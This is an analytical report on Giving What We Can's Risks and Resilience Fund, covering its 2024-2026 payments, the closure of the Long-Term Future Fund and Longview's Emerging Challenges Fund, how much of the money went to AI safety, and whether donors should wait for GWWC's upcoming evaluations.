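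Elliot Davies, another commenter in the discussion huw started, warned that health and animal welfare evaluations could become steadily more rigorous while those for long-term causes did not. Whitfield replied that repeated evaluations push every cause area to improve, because a fund that falls behind its rivals risks losing its recommendation. This has worked at least once, when Animal Charity Evaluators changed its Movement Grants programme after GWWC's criticisms in 2023 and GWWC recommended the programme in 2024.

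Giving What We Can's *Our 2024 evaluations of evaluators* covers one health fund and two animal welfare programmes, but no catastrophic-risk funds, and leaves the 2023 approvals in place. When choosing whom to examine, GWWC considered how likely it was to reach a justifiable conclusion in the time available. This is a sensible use of a small team, but it steers attention away from catastrophic risks, where conclusions are hardest to justify.

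In 2025 GWWC examined only GiveWell, which it continued to rely on, and the Happier Lives Institute, which it again didn't recommend. In its reply to the results, the institute described direct comparison with GiveWell as a high hurdle. After three rounds, GiveWell was still the only health evaluator that GWWC relied on, which lends some support to Lerner's doubts.

GWWC defended its older approvals by arguing that grantmakers change more slowly than individual charities. In 2024 it stopped recommending The Humane League's campaigns for chickens because the evidence was out of date, but it kept recommending the Animal Welfare Fund, which it had also last examined in 2023. Yet it had declined to recommend the Founders Pledge health fund partly because one researcher had left, so it knew a fund could change quickly.

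In the 2025 announcement, GWWC listed new evaluations of both catastrophic-risk funds among its next priorities. Its 2023 evaluations were still in effect almost three years later, when a successor replaced the Long-Term Future Fund in August 2026. Longview's fund was also due to close that year. According to Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds*, the approval of the old fund doesn't apply to its successor, which GWWC will probably evaluate in early 2027.

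## The Risks and Resilience Fund: where its money went and what happens now

Giving What We Can (GWWC) paid out about $2.2 million from its Risks and Resilience Fund between early 2024 and July 2026. Half went to the Long-Term Future Fund and half to the Emerging Challenges Fund, both of which are now closing. Probably around four-fifths of the total supported work on AI. Gifts made since October 2026 may not be paid out until spring 2027, so donors who want their money to reach AI safety soon would probably do better to give elsewhere.

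### Payments since 2024

Giving What We Can lists the fund's payments in dollars, pounds and euros. The table shows them all in dollars, rounded to the nearest thousand, using rates of $1.32 to the pound and $1.13 to the euro for every year.

| Year | To the Long-Term Future Fund | To the Emerging Challenges Fund | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | $203,000 | $205,000 | $408,000 |
| 2025 | $652,000 | $642,000 | $1,294,000 |
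| 2026, to July | $225,000 | $232,000 | $458,000 |
| All | $1,080,000 | $1,080,000 | $2,160,000 |

The choice of exchange rates has little effect on the 2025 total, which would rise by only about $40,000 if the pound and the euro were both worth 10% more.

GWWC kept its promise to split the money equally. The yearly figures differ slightly because some payments went out late, but by July 2026 the two funds had received identical amounts in each currency.

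The largest payment to the Long-Term Future Fund, $376,775.23 in December 2025, looks like a sudden burst of generosity but was mostly a backlog. The fund's parent, EA Funds, was merging with the Centre for Effective Altruism, and GWWC explains that the payment includes money from earlier months because of the merger. It exactly equals what Longview's fund had received in dollars in July, October and December:

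$325,155.74 + $24,982.57 + $26,636.92 = $376,775.23

The Long-Term Future Fund therefore got its half of the July money about five months after Longview did. The July round was also unusually large. Its two halves came to about $770,000, or 59% of the total for 2025, so one or two big donors may explain much of that year's growth.

The fund is only one of several channels. *GWWC's 2025 impact evaluation* reports that donors and pledgers record more than $80 million a year with GWWC. The Risks and Resilience Fund paid out less than 2% of that amount in 2025. People could also give directly to either of the two funds, to other funds, or to an AI safety organisation of their choice.

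### What a $1,000 gift paid for

If someone had given the fund $1,000 in May 2025, Longview's fund would have received $500 in July, and the Long-Term Future Fund would have received the other $500 in December.

Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) report in *May 2023 to March 2024* that the Long-Term Future Fund paid $5.4 million to 141 grantees in 11 months, an average of $38,000 each. It approved about one application in five. One grantee, Logan Smith, received $40,000 for six months' work on AI safety, so $500 would have paid for a little over two days. Smith's team used sparse autoencoders, a technique for finding human-interpretable patterns inside a language model. Zhang considered this line of research among the most meaningful advances of 2023, but a senior AI safety researcher objected that similar work by the AI company Anthropic was much more valuable.

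A $500 gift would have made a bigger difference to Joshua Clymer, who needed only $1,500 to rent processors for an experiment. Clymer found that models trained to follow instructions on easy tasks didn't naturally follow them on hard ones, even when they could probably have answered correctly.

The fund's managers disagreed about other grants. Alignment Ecosystem Development received $99,330 to maintain websites that introduce people to AI safety. One manager strongly supported the grant, but two others who examined it closely doubted that it was good enough. The managers approved it in a vote. Their general policy was to favor a project when one of them was very enthusiastic and the rest were neutral, because they thought this was more likely to find the rare big success than funding only projects that everyone moderately liked.

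Zhang and colleagues warn that the grants they highlight are probably better than the ones an extra donation would fund. The Long-Term Future Fund's *The Grant Decision Boundary* gives fictionalised examples of projects the fund only just accepted or rejected, including a six-month stipend for independent research on detecting deception. A donor's $500 would more likely have helped a project like that than one of the highlighted grants.

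Longview's half went into larger grants. *Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF* (Longview Philanthropy, November 2025) reported $1.5 million from 2,171 donors that year and described six grants. If those grants used all the money, they averaged $250,000, and $500 would have covered 0.2% of an average grant. Some recipients worked on rules for advanced AI in the United States and Europe, getting people with the right skills into government, or talks between the United States and China about AI and arms control. Others studied what AI systems can do, whether they could help someone misuse biology, and how they may affect society.

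### How much was for AI

In 2024 Longview's fund made grants worth $1.29 million. The largest item, $733,000 or 57% of the total, went to six civil society organisations that were helping to draft a code of practice under the European Union's AI Act, according to Longview Philanthropy. Another $300,000 went to two organisations that place technical experts in government or advise it on both AI and biosecurity. Including these, AI's share was 80%. In 2023, three projects that were plainly about AI received 59% of the money. AI's share probably rose in 2025, since nearly all of that year's six grants were related to AI.

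There seems to be no official figure for the Long-Term Future Fund's AI share, but it was clearly higher. In *Does the Long-Term Future Fund provide funding for anything*, an applicant complained of finding no recent grants for catastrophic risks other than AI and biosecurity. Someone replying for the fund agreed that such grants were rare and said biosecurity grants had recently become relatively rare too. Five of the six grants that Zhang and colleagues highlighted were for AI, and those five accounted for 95% of the money. Outsiders can't calculate an exact share because grantees who received about a tenth of the fund's money in that period asked for no public report.

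If 90% of the Long-Term Future Fund's half and 57–80% of Longview's half went to AI, then $735–850 of a $1,000 gift did. At those rates, the Risks and Resilience Fund sent roughly $1 million to AI work in 2025. That is a little over a fifth of the $4.6 million that pledgers probably give to AI risk each year, although some of the fund's donors haven't taken a pledge.

### Why the Long-Term Future Fund closed

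All the Long-Term Future Fund's managers decided to step back in 2026. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, explains the decision in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, speaking only for himself.

When the fund began in 2017, few others made grants for AI safety. By 2026 several grantmakers ran large programmes for the researchers and small projects it had supported, and its managers thought they could do more good in other ways. Parikh also doubts that full-time grantmaking gives people a deep enough understanding of the field to notice good ideas that others have missed. The fund had relied on part-time grantmakers who spent most of their time on research, policy or running organisations.

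His other reason was friction with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Some of the grants that most excited him went to individuals or for-profit companies, or supported work close to politics, which created legal and reputational risks for the Centre. Over time he came to consider only grants the Centre could easily handle. He thinks its caution is reasonable but didn't want to work within it.

Parikh argued that EA Funds should not give the name to a new team, because the fund's record reflected the judgement of particular people and their successors should earn their own reputation.

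The fund still had about $3.7 million when it announced the closure, enough for nearly eight months of spending at its 2023–2024 pace. The outgoing managers are distributing about $2.8 million to existing applicants and other projects, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new platform started by one of them, Oliver Habryka. Evaluators rank projects, and each funder decides how much weight to give each evaluator. If two funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away, so for a $100,000 project, a funder with $2 million would pay $20,000 and one with $8 million would pay $80,000.

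Lightcone agreed to waive its 5% fee on the Long-Term Future Fund's money to avoid an apparent conflict of interest. A commenter welcomed this but pointed out that the more important conflict is in choosing who gets the grants. The field is so small that many recipients will probably be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them.

The remaining $0.9 million or so went to the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds launched on 11 August 2026, according to EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* (2026). Because the old fund's balance probably included money from GWWC's donors, some of their gifts may have gone to a fund that GWWC has not evaluated.

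### Why Longview closed its fund

Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund* gives a simpler reason, which is that a public fund covering several causes takes sustained time and attention, and the organisation is better suited to advising major donors. This is plausible, since Longview directed more than $50 million in 2025, over thirty times what its public fund raised.

GWWC was a much more important supporter of Longview's fund than of the Long-Term Future Fund. Its payments of $1.08 million equal almost a third of the more than $3.5 million that Longview's fund had granted since August 2022, compared with about 3% of the nearly $35 million that the Long-Term Future Fund granted over its lifetime.

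Longview still makes AI grants through its private Frontier AI Fund. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*, the fund raised $20 million and paid $11.1 million to 18 organisations in its first nine months, but Longview offers the fund's report to people considering gifts of more than $100,000. Longview suggests that donors to the closed public fund try GWWC's Risks and Resilience Fund, though it says it has not evaluated that fund in depth. The suggestion is a little circular, because GWWC's fund had relied on Longview to spend half its money.

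### What happens to new gifts

GWWC wanted to complete several evaluations for global catastrophic risks in 2026. According to its plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund, it approached eight evaluators, but only Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund was ready. GWWC aimed to have a result by December, but none seems to have appeared by 5 December, and its *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* page still lists the fund as unevaluated.

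What happens to a gift depends on when GWWC receives it:

| Received | Where the money goes |
| --- | --- |
| Before October 2026 | The two closing funds, for their final grants in late 2026 |
| October–December 2026 | Partly to the Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund if GWWC decides to rely on it, and the rest after the early 2027 evaluations |
| From January 2027 | Wherever the new evaluations lead, with quarterly payments expected to resume from April |

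If the nuclear fund fails its evaluation, GWWC will hold all the money from the last quarter of 2026. Even if the fund passes, GWWC doesn't expect to give it everything, because nuclear policy is only one way to reduce catastrophic risk. If GWWC finds no one to rely on in its 2027 evaluations, it will probably choose grants itself with expert advice.

If the evaluations finish on time, the plan adds perhaps only one to three months to the usual wait. GWWC normally pays out each quarter's gifts during the following quarter, so it would have paid out money from late 2026 around March 2027 anyway. The amount at stake is also modest, since the payments in March 2026 came to about $200,000.

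Donors may still be surprised by the wait. Giving What We Can's *You can help reduce the greatest risks to humanity*, a page made with the video channel Rational Animations, invites people to give to the fund. Its main text promises quarterly grants and says a donation today directly increases what grantmakers can do, but it doesn't mention that new gifts may wait. GWWC explains this on the fund's own page and should add the same warning to the campaign page.

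### The funds GWWC lists but has not evaluated

For donors who want faster grants or have a particular worldview, GWWC suggests three alternatives, though it doesn't yet recommend any of them.

| Fund | Likely share for AI | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transformative AI Fund | Nearly all | Launched in August 2026, with its first report due by the end of the year |
| Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund | 59% in 2025, including grants shared with biological risks | Ten grants in 2025, mostly for policy and diplomacy |
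| Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund | Little | Longview's wider nuclear grantmaking |

The Transformative AI Fund is the closest replacement for the Long-Term Future Fund. It takes applications at any time and typically gives $10,000–$150,000 to individuals, new organisations or new projects, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. Most of the money will go to technical safety research and AI governance. A small part may support work on other questions, such as whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. The fund pays for nuclear or biological work only where AI is involved.

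The new fund's head, Lowe Lundin, previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation and works on the fund full-time. Having a full-time head could fix the slow replies that GWWC criticised at the old fund, but EA Funds expects delays in the first few months while the new team settles in. EA Funds also warns that most grants will achieve little and that a few big successes will have to justify the rest.

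GWWC can't evaluate the new team until the team has made some grants. But in *Transformative AI Fund*, GWWC sees a positive signal in the old managers' decision to give the new fund roughly $1 million that they could have distributed themselves. This signal is fairly weak because both funds belong to EA Funds and Parikh advises the new one. He also wanted to preserve a place where people with early projects could apply without an introduction. That is a reason to start such a fund, but it doesn't show that this team will choose well.

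The Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund supports work to prevent arms races and stop conflicts from escalating to nuclear war. AI is relevant mainly because it could complicate leaders' decisions in a crisis, so the fund doesn't help a donor whose aim is AI safety. There is a good case that nuclear weapons policy needs money. In January 2026 a consortium co-founded by Longview and Founders Pledge awarded $5.44 million to 12 projects after receiving nearly 500 applications, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Twelve organizations receive $5.4 million in grants* (2026). Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* puts the value of the promising proposals at more than $68 million, so the consortium could fund only about 8% of that amount.

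### Whether to wait for the evaluations

GWWC argues that waiting is better than making a less informed choice sooner. This makes sense for someone who has no strong view about which catastrophic risk matters most and wants GWWC to decide. That donor loses little by waiting a few months, and the new evaluations could help GWWC avoid giving the money to a weak fund.

EA Funds makes the opposite case for AI. It cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that fortunes made in AI could add $37–100 billion a year to what donors intend to give, and her view that the next 12 to 18 months will largely determine whether enough organisations exist to use that money well. New organisations need time to grow, so a $25,000 grant now could prepare one to use millions later. EA Funds has an interest in this argument because it is raising money for such grants, but the argument doesn't depend on the whole $100 billion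 arriving. If AI safety is likely to have much more money in two years, an ordinary donor's $1,000 will probably matter more now.

A donor can weigh the value lost by waiting for an evaluation against what the evaluation might gain. If giving directly to an AI fund in December gets the money there six months sooner, and a dollar for AI safety loses 2% of its value each month, waiting would reduce the donation's value by 11%. The evaluation would have to lead to a fund about 13% better to make up for that. At 5% a month, the fund would have to be 36% better. Evaluations could produce gains that large if AI funds differ widely in quality and GWWC can tell which are best, but in 2023 it couldn't tell which of its two funds was better.

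A direct gift may also take time to reach a project. Both the Long-Term Future Fund and Founders Pledge's fund have held millions of dollars in unspent gifts. Giving directly could therefore save much less than six months, especially while the Transformative AI Fund's team is still new.

Even so, a donor who cares only about AI safety has little reason to choose the Risks and Resilience Fund in late 2026. Besides the delay, part of the gift may go to nuclear policy, and the Transformative AI Fund is one of the most likely places for the AI portion to go anyway. Donors who are unsure about the new team could wait for its first quarterly report before giving. They would then have some grants to judge, and they wouldn't be tied to GWWC's timetable.
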